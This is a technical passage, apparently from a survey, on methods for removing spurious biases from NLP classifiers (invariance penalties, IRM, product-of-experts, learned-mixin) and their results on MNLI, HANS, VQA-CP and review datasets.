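| Text produces label, with confounding and no selection | No | independent of Z |
| Text produces label, with selection and no confounding | Yes, if the association is purely spurious | independent of Z given Y |

In the coin example, a classifier that outputs G is invariant, and its output is independent of U. But among helpful reviews, it outputs 1 every time when U = 0 and half the time when U = 1. Penalizing conditional dependence would therefore count against it for not relying on the bias. Reimers and colleagues showed that penalizing unconditional dependence can count against a perfect classifier, and under confounding the conditional penalty can cause a similar problem.

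Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a term that they add to the cross-entropy. They measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It compares how similar predictions are within a group with how similar they are across groups, and with a suitable measure of similarity it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For binary Y and Z, the two penalties are

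marginal: MMD(f(X) when Z = 0, f(X) when Z = 1)

conditional: the same distance among examples with Y = 0, plus the same distance among examples with Y = 1

This training needs a value of Z, or a proxy for it, for every training example. It doesn't need a bias-only model, but the analyst must know the direction of causation.

### Experiments on reviews and MNLI

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at various strengths. In the first experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The label was whether the review had a high star rating, so the label shapes the text. They sampled the data so that suffix and label matched in only 30% of cases, which meant each suffix usually went with the opposite label. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted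 label changed. The rate fell to 1.4% with the conditional penalty, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties also lowered accuracy considerably.

Two further datasets use real review text, with the star rating as Z, a proxy for sentiment. In the first, which has 58,393 training reviews, the label is whether readers found the review helpful. In the second, which has 157,616, the label is whether the product is tagged "Clothing", a category that shapes what the reviewer writes. Veitch and colleagues created the confounding in the helpfulness data by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The helpfulness label therefore depends on both the text and the rating, much as the label in the coin example depends on both coins.

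The invariance test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both datasets. On the clothing-tag data, the model was more sensitive with the marginal penalty than with no penalty.

The association between sentiment and label in the test sets ranged from 0.3, as in the training data, to 0.8. As it rose, models without a penalty lost accuracy steeply, and at 0.8 they did worse than chance on the helpfulness data. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted test sets and somewhat worse on data like the training set.

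For MNLI, Z was whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy for each combination of label and negation and took the lowest as the worst-group accuracy. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. If the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, which satisfies any independence condition but gives a worst-group accuracy of zero.

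A second theorem shows that, among invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss on any distribution with the same graph and label proportions, even if Y and Z are associated differently there. In the confounded case, the proof also requires that the association be purely spurious and that x^g and the confounder have additive effects on the label. The coin example violates additivity because the readers' generosity affects the label only when the review is uninformative. If generous readers became more common, a larger share of uninformative reviews would get votes, so p(y|x^g) would change.

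### Independence without invariance

By the theorem, an invariant classifier must satisfy the independence condition, but a classifier can satisfy the condition without being invariant. Suppose half of all reviews mention pizza and half end with an exclamation mark, independently of each other and of the label. If a classifier outputs "positive" only when exactly one of the two is present, its output is independent of whether the review mentions pizza, with or without conditioning on the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" always changes the output.

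Cross-entropy would rule out this classifier, which is right only half the time. But Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if Z changed. They also prove that in almost every causal model whose variables are all discrete, the only invariant functions are those of variables that Z does not influence. If Z affects everything in the text, only a constant output is invariant. Counting how often predictions flip after an edit, as Veitch and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence of invariance than a small penalty does, at least for the kinds of edit tested.

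Another limitation Veitch and colleagues note is that their graphs assume Z and x^g have no common cause of their own. If, say, careful writers prefer certain genres and also write clearer reviews, enforcing independence discards more information than invariance requires.

### Several environments in place of a bias-only model

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, does not require conditional independence and in its basic form needs neither a bias-only model nor a label for Z. It needs training data from several environments, such as different websites, in which the biased feature predicts the label to different degrees. The aim is to find a representation Φ of the text on which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

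minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w′∘Φ) over all w′ in every e

Solving this exactly is impractical. The usual version lets Φ output the logits directly, multiplies them by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and penalises each environment's slope with respect to w:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

If scaling the logits up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there. Suppose a biased token matches a two-valued label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. Ordinary training pools the two environments and learns a probability of 0.8 that the token matches the label, which is a logit of ±1.39. The slope of the loss with respect to this scaling is (0.8 − 0.7) × 1.39 = 0.139 in the first environment and −0.139 in the second, so both contribute to the penalty. A task-relevant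 feature that matches the label 75% of the time in both environments has a slope of zero in each. The token gives the lower loss without the penalty, but once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 3.2, the classifier that uses the task-relevant feature has the lower total.

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, starting with a toy task that nearly meets these conditions. In the task, a one-letter premise entails a hypothesis that starts with the same letter. They made a quarter of the training labels wrong and added to the hypothesis a second letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. At test time, the second letter always indicated the wrong label. Ordinary training scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test data, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%.

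IRM's advantage shrank on real sentences. Using BERT and SNLI, the team prefixed each hypothesis with a token that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the token was always wrong at test time, ordinary training scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without tokens scored 88.9%. IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ordinary training lost.

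Natural biases also make a bias-only model necessary again. Dranker and colleagues used one to sort the training pairs by whether the bias pointed to the correct label, and mixed the pairs into environments of different bias strength. On SNLI pairs where the hypothesis-only bias was misleading, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.1%, but on pairs where it was helpful, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.4%. For word overlap on MNLI, the corresponding score on misleading pairs rose from 62.7 to 64.1, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

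On HANS, IRM did worse than ordinary training. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the biases in HANS differ from those in their environments. A more specific reason may be that all the non-entailments in HANS have full overlap. In their breakdown of MNLI by class, IRM's gain came from entailments with little overlap, while accuracy fell slightly on non-entailments with high overlap. IRM did best when there was plenty of training data, many examples contained the biased feature, and that feature strongly predicted the label. With smaller training sets, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

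### A test of IRM under three causal structures

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the origin of the bias matters to IRM. They used three datasets: helpfulness of Amazon book reviews, topics of news articles, and genres of film descriptions. They treated the first two as cases where the text produces the label and the third as a case where the label shapes the text. For each dataset they created three kinds of bias:

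- For a label-generated bias, they inserted words such as "sun" or "moon" that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- For confounding, a hidden variable altered some of the labels and also determined the inserted word, with 1% noise in one environment and 10% in the other.
- For selection, they inserted nothing but kept mostly examples in which an existing feature, such as the length of the article, agreed with the label.

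The test sets reversed each bias. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the bias | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, including those with confounding, but scored between 2.2 and 11.7 points lower on data that resembled the training set. The method can work under confounding because it looks for a relation that stays constant between environments. In these data, the hidden variable affected the labels in the same way in every environment, and only the inserted word's reliability varied. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM systematically fails if the hidden variable's effect on the label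 varies instead.

The confounding results are less secure than the others. In the paper's search over penalty weights, with results averaged over different strengths of bias, ordinary training beat IRM under confounding on all three datasets, at every weight and level of label noise, although the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better. The team also chose its default weight by accuracy on the reversed data, which an analyst would not normally have. It trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

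Label proportions were equal in every environment. This matters for the film genres because, if the label shapes the text and label proportions vary across environments, p(y|x^g) also varies, as it did for the lukewarm reviews. IRM would then penalise a classifier for using x^g correctly.

Two further tests used less artificial biases. In short biographies, gender predicts profession, and the team built two training environments in which 99% and 80% of the examples had the typical gender for their profession. On test data with this relation fully reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

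The other test inserted Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. A strong IRM penalty changed these to 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. With the penalty, inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews raised accuracy by 5 points, so the classifier had partly reversed the cue. This reversal is not visible in the averages over both classes.

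### When the biased part adds information

All these methods try to stop the classifier from using Z, which can be a mistake. Veitch and colleagues give an extreme example in which the whole text consists of one feature that is present only if Y and Z are both 1. An invariant classifier must ignore this feature and give every text the same output, even though any text with the feature has label 1 in every setting.

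Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for keeping biased features in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, first posted in 2025. In their example, a blurred photograph could show a cow or a camel, and a desert background makes a camel more likely. They argue that x^b is useful whenever p(y|x^g, x^b) differs from p(y|x^g). If both probabilities are known exactly, using x^b lowers the average cross-entropy by I(y; x^b|x^g), the information that x^b adds about the label once x^g is known. This quantity is zero for the thumbs-up symbol, which only repeats "delicious", and positive for pizza, which raises the probability that a lukewarm review is positive from 0.6 to 0.857.

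The gain depends on knowing how x^b relates to the label in the new setting. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* relearns that relation by using the predictions from x^g as provisional labels. Li and colleagues extend this method to allow the label proportions to change between settings. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their method averaged 83.4% on the style left out of training, compared with 81.2% for the earlier method, 78.3% for IRM and 78.0% for ordinary training. They tested only on images, so the size of any gain on text is unknown.

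The argument for using the bias also relies on conditional independence. Li and colleagues combine the two parts with the same log-odds formula as the factorisation, and their graph has the label shaping both parts. The correction for errors in the provisional labels ŷ needs the assumption as well. If h₁ is the share of positive examples that ŷ gets right and h₀ the share of negative ones, then

p(y = 1|x^b) = (p(ŷ = 1|x^b) + h₀ − 1)/(h₀ + h₁ − 1)

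The formula is correct only if h₀ and h₁ are the same for every value of x^b. In the coin example, with G as the provisional label, h₀ is 1 and h₁ is 2/3. Half the reviews have G = 1 whether U is 0 or 1, so the formula gives 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 in both cases. The correct values are 0.5 for U = 0 and 1 for U = 1, so the correction would treat an informative feature as useless.

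## When the text reveals whether the bias is reliable

A biased feature can predict the label well in some training texts and be useless in others. Suppose restaurant reviews come from two websites, each with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. On the first site, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. On the second, only half are. Each site also adds its own closing line to every review. The closing line alone doesn't help predict the rating, but it shows how well the word "pizza" predicts it. If the bias-only model uses only "pizza", the closing line is part of x^g, and x^g and x^b are no longer independent given the label.

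### The Dependent dataset

Clark and colleagues built their Dependent dataset to reproduce this situation. They added one token to the start and one to the end of every MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the pairs, the first token matches the label with probability 0.9 and the final token is "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the final token is "1". The bias-only model receives only the first token.

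In a set of 1,500 pairs with the same label, 1,200 end in "0", and the first token matches the label in 1,080 of them. The other 300 end in "1", and the first token matches by chance in 100. So 92% of the pairs with a matching first token end in "0", compared with 38% of the rest. Within a label, the first token therefore carries information about the final one.

The final token does not predict the label by itself, and the two tokens are independent when we don't condition on the label. Unlike the negation word in corpus B, the first token predicts the label, so dividing by its contribution changes the main model's answers.

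### What the ideal main model learns

The dataset's construction determines what a perfectly trained main model would output. The figures in this subsection are calculated from that construction unless described as measurements.

The first token matches the label in 1,180 of the 1,500 pairs, so the bias-only model gives the indicated label a probability of 0.787 and each of the other two 0.107. It gives the same answer whatever the final token is. Now take a pair whose sentences are otherwise uninformative. If it ends in "1", all three labels have a true probability of one third. The ideal main model is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y|x^b), which gives

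indicated label: 0.333/0.787 = 0.42

each other label: 0.333/0.107 = 3.13

These rescale to 0.06 for the indicated label and 0.47 for each of the others. If the pair ends in "0", the true probabilities are 0.9 for the indicated label and 0.05 for each of the others. Division gives 1.14 and 0.47, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.23.

| Final token | True probability of the indicated label | Bias-only model | Ideal main model | Unbiased model |
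|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| "1" | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The main model is wrong in both directions. In log odds, the bias-only model always adds 2.0 in favour of the indicated label over either alternative. When the final token is "0", the evidence should add 2.9, so the main model supplies the missing 0.9 and keeps part of the bias. When the final token is "1", the evidence should add nothing, so the main model subtracts 2.0 to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. At test time the bias-only model is removed but the main model still subtracts 2.0, which is over-compensation. On uninformative text like this, the main model's output is the correction factor r(y), rescaled.

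Clark and colleagues measured the effect on a test set with random first tokens. When the final token was "1", the product-trained model gave the indicated label an average of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. The 22.5% is well above 6% because most MNLI pairs are informative. When the sentences determine the label, dividing by the bias barely changes the prediction, and a random token indicates the correct label a third of the time. As a rough check, suppose that 68% of the pairs determine the label and the rest give no information about it. An unbiased classifier would then reach 79% accuracy, about what the model trained on random tokens achieved. The ideal product-trained model would give the indicated label an average of 25%, close to the measured 22.5%.

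When the bias really is independent, product training leaves the main model neutral towards it, as in the artificial tasks of Ravichander and colleagues.

An analyst who knew about the final token could solve the problem by including it in the bias-only model's input. That model would then output 0.9 or one third, depending on the token, and the ideal main model would output one third in both cases. The problem is harder when the analyst has not noticed the reliability cue.

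### Learned-mixin

To let training find such cues, Clark and colleagues proposed learned-mixin, which adjusts the weight of the bias-only model for each text. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

where p is the main model's output, b is the bias-only model's output and softmax rescales the exponentials to sum to 1. The number g(x) is called the gate. At g = 1 the formula is the ordinary product, at g = 0 the bias-only model has no influence, and above 1 its prediction becomes more extreme. The gate is computed as

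g(x) = softplus(w · h), with softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

where h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned along with the rest of the model. Softplus is always positive, so the gate can weaken or strengthen the bias but cannot reverse it. If pizza reviews were mostly positive on one site and mostly negative on another, the gate could at best ignore "pizza" on the second site. The main model would still have to learn the negative association there.

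In Dependent, the gate worked as intended, averaging 0.00 when the first token was random and 1.91 when it was informative. A gate of 1.45 would be enough to raise the bias-only model's probability from 0.787 to the true 0.9. The main model no longer had anything to cancel on pairs with a random token in training, and it gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5%.

The next table gives accuracy on test sets with random and with informative first tokens.

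| Training method | Random tokens | Informative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2 | 87.9 |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 69.8 | 85.5 |
| Product | 71.9 | 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 |

With random tokens, the product recovers 55% of the accuracy lost to the bias and learned-mixin recovers 80%. The second column shows that the product-trained model is 13 points more accurate when the tokens are informative, so it still follows the first token in many pairs, as the calculated 0.55 would suggest. For learned-mixin the difference is only 2 points. On Indicator and Excluder, where the independence assumption holds, the two methods were within half a point of each other with random tokens.

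A similar pattern appeared without artificial tokens in VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. The bias-only model saw only the type of question, such as "How many", for which the most common training answer is "2". The gate was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17. For "Is this a photo or painting?", the gate was 0.00 because the usual answer to "Is this a" questions is "no". Across the test data, the gate had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the accuracy expected from the bias-only model.

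### Why the training loss does not fix the gate

Xiong and colleagues point out that learned-mixin, unlike the product, is not guaranteed to recover p(y|x^g) even when the independence assumption holds. With a trainable gate g, the best main model is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y|x^b)^g, so every value of g fits the training data equally well.

For the lukewarm pizza review, the true probability of being positive is 0.857, the bias-only model gives 0.8, and the debiased answer is 0.6. The table shows the ideal main model for four gate values. The last column is the entropy of the gated bias-only prediction, which measures how close that prediction is to an even split.

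| Gate | Main model: positive | Combined prediction: positive | Entropy of the gated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The combined prediction is correct in every row, so the loss does not favor any gate value over another. At g = 0 the main model is an ordinary biased classifier. At g = 2 it over-compensates and classifies a mildly positive review as negative, as focal loss with γ = 2 does. In Dependent, too, minimizing the loss does not require particular gate values, so the good values there must have come from how the network learned.

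On question answering, training often ended near the first row. In Adversarial SQuAD, the passage used to answer each question contains an extra sentence that resembles the question. The bias-only model chose sentences by the words they shared with the question. With learned-mixin, the gate averaged 0.13, so the bias-only model had almost no influence, and the result was no better than ordinary training.

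### The entropy penalty

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a term to the loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), with H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j

Here w is a fixed penalty weight, separate from the vector in the gate. The penalty term is the entropy from the last column of the table. It is largest when the gate is 0 and keeps falling as the gate grows, so it discourages the gate from closing but does not favor g = 1. If the main model could compensate perfectly for any gate, even a tiny penalty would push the gate up without limit. In practice, the result depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the rest of the training objective.

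On Adversarial SQuAD, the penalty raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16. The table below compares scores on four test sets. TriviaQA-CP is another question-answering dataset, here with all questions about locations held out for testing. The HANS scores are for BERT.

| Test set | Ordinary | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 0.36 |
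| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 0.4 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 0.03 |

The penalty produces the best score on three of the four, but Clark and colleagues chose its weight using the test data, because none of their datasets had a development set with a related shift. They call this an important caveat. The chosen weights vary 400-fold, from 0.005 on Dependent to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so an analyst without test data would have little basis for choosing one. The product has no such weight to choose, and on both question-answering sets it clearly beats learned-mixin without the penalty.

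*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) explains why tuning on the test set is worse than usual when the test distribution differs from training. The best settings for the two distributions can be far apart, so choosing them on the test set gives the method information about a shift it is supposed to handle without that information. The problem is especially severe on VQA-CP, because answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. A main model that over-compensates can therefore score well. The paper shows that even random answers, drawn in inverse proportion to their training frequency, can beat published methods on some question types.

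*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence that learned-mixin with the penalty benefits from this. Han, Wang and colleagues gave the main model only the image, so it had no link between question and answer to unlearn. Training with learned-mixin and the penalty still improved its accuracy on VQA-CP by a large margin. They conclude that most of the gain comes from penalising the most common training answers. Some of the 52.1% in the table may therefore come from over-compensation that happens to raise accuracy on this test set.

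### HANS and FEVER

HANS provides a test that does not reward the gate in this way, and there learned-mixin scores about 4 points below the plain product. Averaging the BERT results of Clark and colleagues over the three kinds of HANS sentence shows how the two models differ:

| Training method | Entailments | Non-entailments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 84.2 |
| Product | 64.7 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
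| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 84.0 |

The model trained with learned-mixin behaves much like the ordinary one. It keeps its accuracy on entailments and on MNLI, but it still labels most non-entailments as entailments. One would expect this if the main model had kept the overlap rule and the gate had given the bias-only model little weight, although the paper does not report gate values for HANS. Training with the product changes the model's behaviour much more, but the model then misclassifies a third of the entailments.

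Two other groups, both using the penalty, found the same ordering over five runs each. Utama and colleagues measured 64.9% for learned-mixin and 69.2% for the product, and Xiong and colleagues measured 65.5% and 68.1%. With standard deviations of 2.4 to 3.7 points between runs, the second difference could easily be chance, but the product scored higher in all three comparisons.

Utama and colleagues had no development set for tuning, so they used the default penalty weight of 0.03 on MNLI. When the bias-only model used word overlap, learned-mixin caused only a mild loss on MNLI. When it used the hypothesis alone, learned-mixin lowered accuracy on the matched development set from 84.3% to 80.5%, while the product lowered it to 83.5%. The product also did slightly better on the hard pairs, and it scored 61.7% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 60.4% for learned-mixin. A gate that adapts to each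 text did not help on these tasks, perhaps because the texts contain no cue to the bias's reliability as clear as the final token in Dependent.

### Training both parts to be independent

Later methods vary in how much they adapt to individual texts. The weights in Mathew's method depend only on the bias-only model's confidence, so they could not separate the two groups in Dependent, where that confidence is always the same. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which deals with models that combine images and text, goes further than a single gate by using a learned router that assigns each input to one of three branches: one trained normally, one trained to counter image bias, and one trained to counter text bias.

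Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, try to learn two sets of features for which the conditional-independence assumption holds, rather than adjusting the product when it fails. They train a small and a large model together and use only the large one at test time. Each model turns the input into a short list of numbers, and a simple classifier is fitted to predict the label as well as possible from that list alone. The factorisation, including p(y), then combines the two predictions. If both lists contain the same evidence, the product counts it twice and the loss rises, so training favours removing it from one of them.

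In product training with a fixed bias-only model, the main model can offset the double counting by subtracting. Here each classifier must give its own best prediction, so the large model's classifier cannot output 6% for a label whose true probability, given its features, is one third. The small model can also learn from more than one hand-picked feature. On the Dependent dataset, it could in principle use both added tokens, which would make the bias independent of the rest given the label, but the team did not test the method there.

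On VQA-CP, accuracy was 57.7% with ordinary training, 59.1% with the method but no independence constraint, and 68.4% with the constraint. The team set aside 40,000 of the test questions for development and used a single setting for the method's main parameter on every task. This tuning was less favourable than the entropy penalty's, though it still used out-of-distribution data. The constraint mattered much less on language inference. Accuracy on HANS was 61.0% with ordinary training, 64.3% with the two models but no constraint, and 64.4% with it. On photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, the constraint lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point. The team attributes this to the model fitting its training images almost perfectly, which breaks the step that finds the best classifier.

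## Features that are both biased and necessary

The methods so far all require a text that separates into x^b and x^g. Negation and word overlap, the standard test cases for debiasing, belong to both. They are biased features because they predict the training label partly through how people wrote the examples, but they also help determine the correct label.

### A calculation with "isn't"

Suppose reviewers write four sentences equally often. This is the setting of Eisenstein's grammar in which speakers negate half of all their sentences.

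| Verb | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | positive | negative |
| "isn't" | negative | positive |

Half the sentences with "isn't" are positive, so "isn't" alone gives a probability of 0.5, and so does "disappointing". If the verb is x^b and the adjective is x^g, the factorisation gives both labels the same value for "isn't disappointing":

0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5

The sentence is certainly positive. As in corpus B, all the information is in the correction factor r(y), which is 2 for positive and 0 for negative.

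Product-of-experts training still gives the right answer because the main model uses the whole sentence, including x^b. But the result is not p(y|x^g), which the method is supposed to estimate. A classifier given only the adjective could not determine the label.

Moving "isn't" to x^g does not help. If x^g contains both the verb and the adjective, there is no x^b left to divide out, even in a dataset where people mostly use "isn't" to complain. If "isn't" belongs to both x^g and x^b, the two overlap and conditional independence fails.

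Dividing by the bias does harm when negation predicts the label and the phrases are less clear-cut. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, but 80% of reviews with a negation are negative. A sixth of the negated reviews use "not disappointing", and 70% of these are positive. The rest use "not great", and 90% of these are negative. For "not disappointing", dividing by the bias gives 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for positive and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for negative, so the main model's probability of positive rises from 0.70 to 0.90. For "not great", its probability of negative falls from 0.90 to 0.69. These figures would be right on a site where negated reviews were evenly split between the labels and the wording within each label stayed the same. If the phrases mean what they meant before, the original figures are right, and the main model has wrongly discounted the negation as evidence when it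 is part of each phrase's meaning.

Word overlap works similarly. Every word in "The actor paid the doctor" appears in both "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails it, and "The doctor paid the actor", which does not. Who paid whom determines the label, but only because the premise and hypothesis share the same people and verb. If the hypothesis is "The teacher paid the doctor", neither premise shows whether it is true.

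### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues describe such features with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let x_i be a feature of a text with label y, and let the context be everything else in the text. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced:

PN = p(label ≠ y after replacing x_i | x_i is present, the label is y)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce y:

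PS = p(label = y after adding x_i | x_i is absent, the label is not y)

How necessary a feature is depends on the context, so the figure for a feature is an average over texts. "Not" is usually necessary for a contradiction, but if the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!", the pair is still a contradiction without the "not". A film title is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but it matters in a review that compares the film with *Titanic*.

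Joshi and colleagues measure how spurious a feature is by the degree to which it is not sufficient, 1 − PS. They divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, which have low necessity, and necessary ones. They estimated necessity by having a language model replace the feature with something else that fitted the context, then relabelling the resulting texts themselves. The table combines these estimates with their judgements.

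| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Director's name in a film review | low | low |
| "!!" added to an NLI hypothesis | 0 | low |
| Negation word in an NLI hypothesis | 0.8 | low |
| High word overlap in NLI | 0.7 | low |

The estimates come from only 20 examples. Even with 20 examples per feature, an estimate of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.56 to 0.94. That is precise enough to distinguish the estimate for negation from the one for "!!", but not from the one for overlap.

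In the four-sentence language, adding "isn't" to the only positive sentence without it makes that sentence negative, so PS for the negative label is 1. By this formula "isn't" is not spurious at all, which is odd because the label can't be predicted from "isn't" alone. The formula covers only texts that do not yet have the label, so it leaves out the negative sentence that "isn't" would turn positive. In real reviews PS is lower, because adding one "not" rarely reverses a whole review.

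Averaging a word's effect can also hide that the word is necessary. Wang and Culotta estimate a word's effect by matching each sentence that contains it with the most similar sentence that does not, and averaging the differences in label. Their method matches "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin" and finds no difference. In the four-sentence language, "isn't" lowers the label in one match and raises it in the other, so its average effect is also zero.

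This matters for a proposed alternative to removing features. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that a classifier should give a feature the effect it really has on the label. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a classifier when the review is otherwise hostile but helps when the wording is ambiguous. They estimate the average effect τ of adding the feature, and one version of their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

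(f(text with the feature) − f(text without it) − τ)²

On film reviews and toxic comments, the approach improved accuracy both overall and on the examples that break the correlation. It suits a rating, which pushes the sentiment the same way in almost any review, but not "isn't", whose effect varies. With τ = 0, a perfect classifier of the four sentences incurs a penalty of 1 on each, while one that always outputs 0.5 incurs none.

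### Two tests of word overlap

A tester can check whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. Changing a necessary feature should change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the feature and change the context instead. HANS does this for overlap. But Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the context introduces new features, which can also cause a model to fail.

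All the models were trained on MNLI. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on HANS and on the MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS: entailment | HANS: non-entailment | MNLI high overlap: entailment | MNLI high overlap: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

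RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap in HANS, where the gap between the labels is 43.7 points, compared with 3.5 points on MNLI. Classifying the non-entailments in HANS often requires understanding passives or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so part of the low score is due to unfamiliar constructions.

The MNLI figure may be off in the other direction. If the development set resembles the training set, a model can get many of these pairs right just by detecting a negation that appears only in the premise. The true reliance on overlap probably lies between the two results.

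In the *UNMASK* experiments on MNLI, removing high overlap lowered the average probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, the largest effect of any pattern. But removing overlap from an entailed pair while keeping the label requires paraphrasing, and a paraphrase is harder to recognise than a repetition. The drop could therefore reflect the harder task as well as the loss of a shortcut.

### What balancing teaches

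Balancing the data also affects the two kinds of feature differently. If "!!" occurs equally often with every label, it no longer correlates with the label, and a classifier can treat texts with and without it alike. Balancing overlap against the label doesn't remove the connection between overlap and the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-large on one group of MNLI pairs, with equal numbers of each label, and testing it on another. The groups were pairs with overlap above 80% and pairs with overlap below 20% in one experiment, and pairs with and without an added "!!" in the other.

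Accuracy hardly depended on the "!!" but varied a great deal with overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. A high-overlap entailment often depends on a synonym, such as "whole week" for "entire week", while a low-overlap one may depend on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold.

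The contrast comes partly from the experiment's design. The team added or deleted "!!" on otherwise ordinary pairs, so the two groups contained the same kinds of inference. The overlap groups contained different kinds, and the model had seen only one of them. The experiment shows that a balanced classifier need not be equally accurate with and without a necessary feature. Unequal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a remaining bias, and the experiment does not show that balancing fails.

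Balancing can still help with necessary features, but it does so by training the model more on constructions that are hard to learn. Positive reviews with a negation often contain such constructions, for example a double negative or a comparison, and balancing gives these reviews more weight. As with the 13 exceptions for "nobody" in SNLI, the benefit depends on having enough different examples. Joshi and colleagues conclude that models need to be larger or to be trained on more examples of rare combinations.

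### Removing a feature from the representation

A classifier based on BERT or RoBERTa turns each text into a vector, its representation, and then predicts the label from that vector. Some debiasing methods try to delete the biased feature from the vector. Iterative null-space projection does this one direction at a time. It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the feature from the vector h, and then removes the direction that this classifier used:

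h ← h − (w · h) w/‖w‖²

It then trains another linear classifier on what is left and repeats the step until none can predict the feature.

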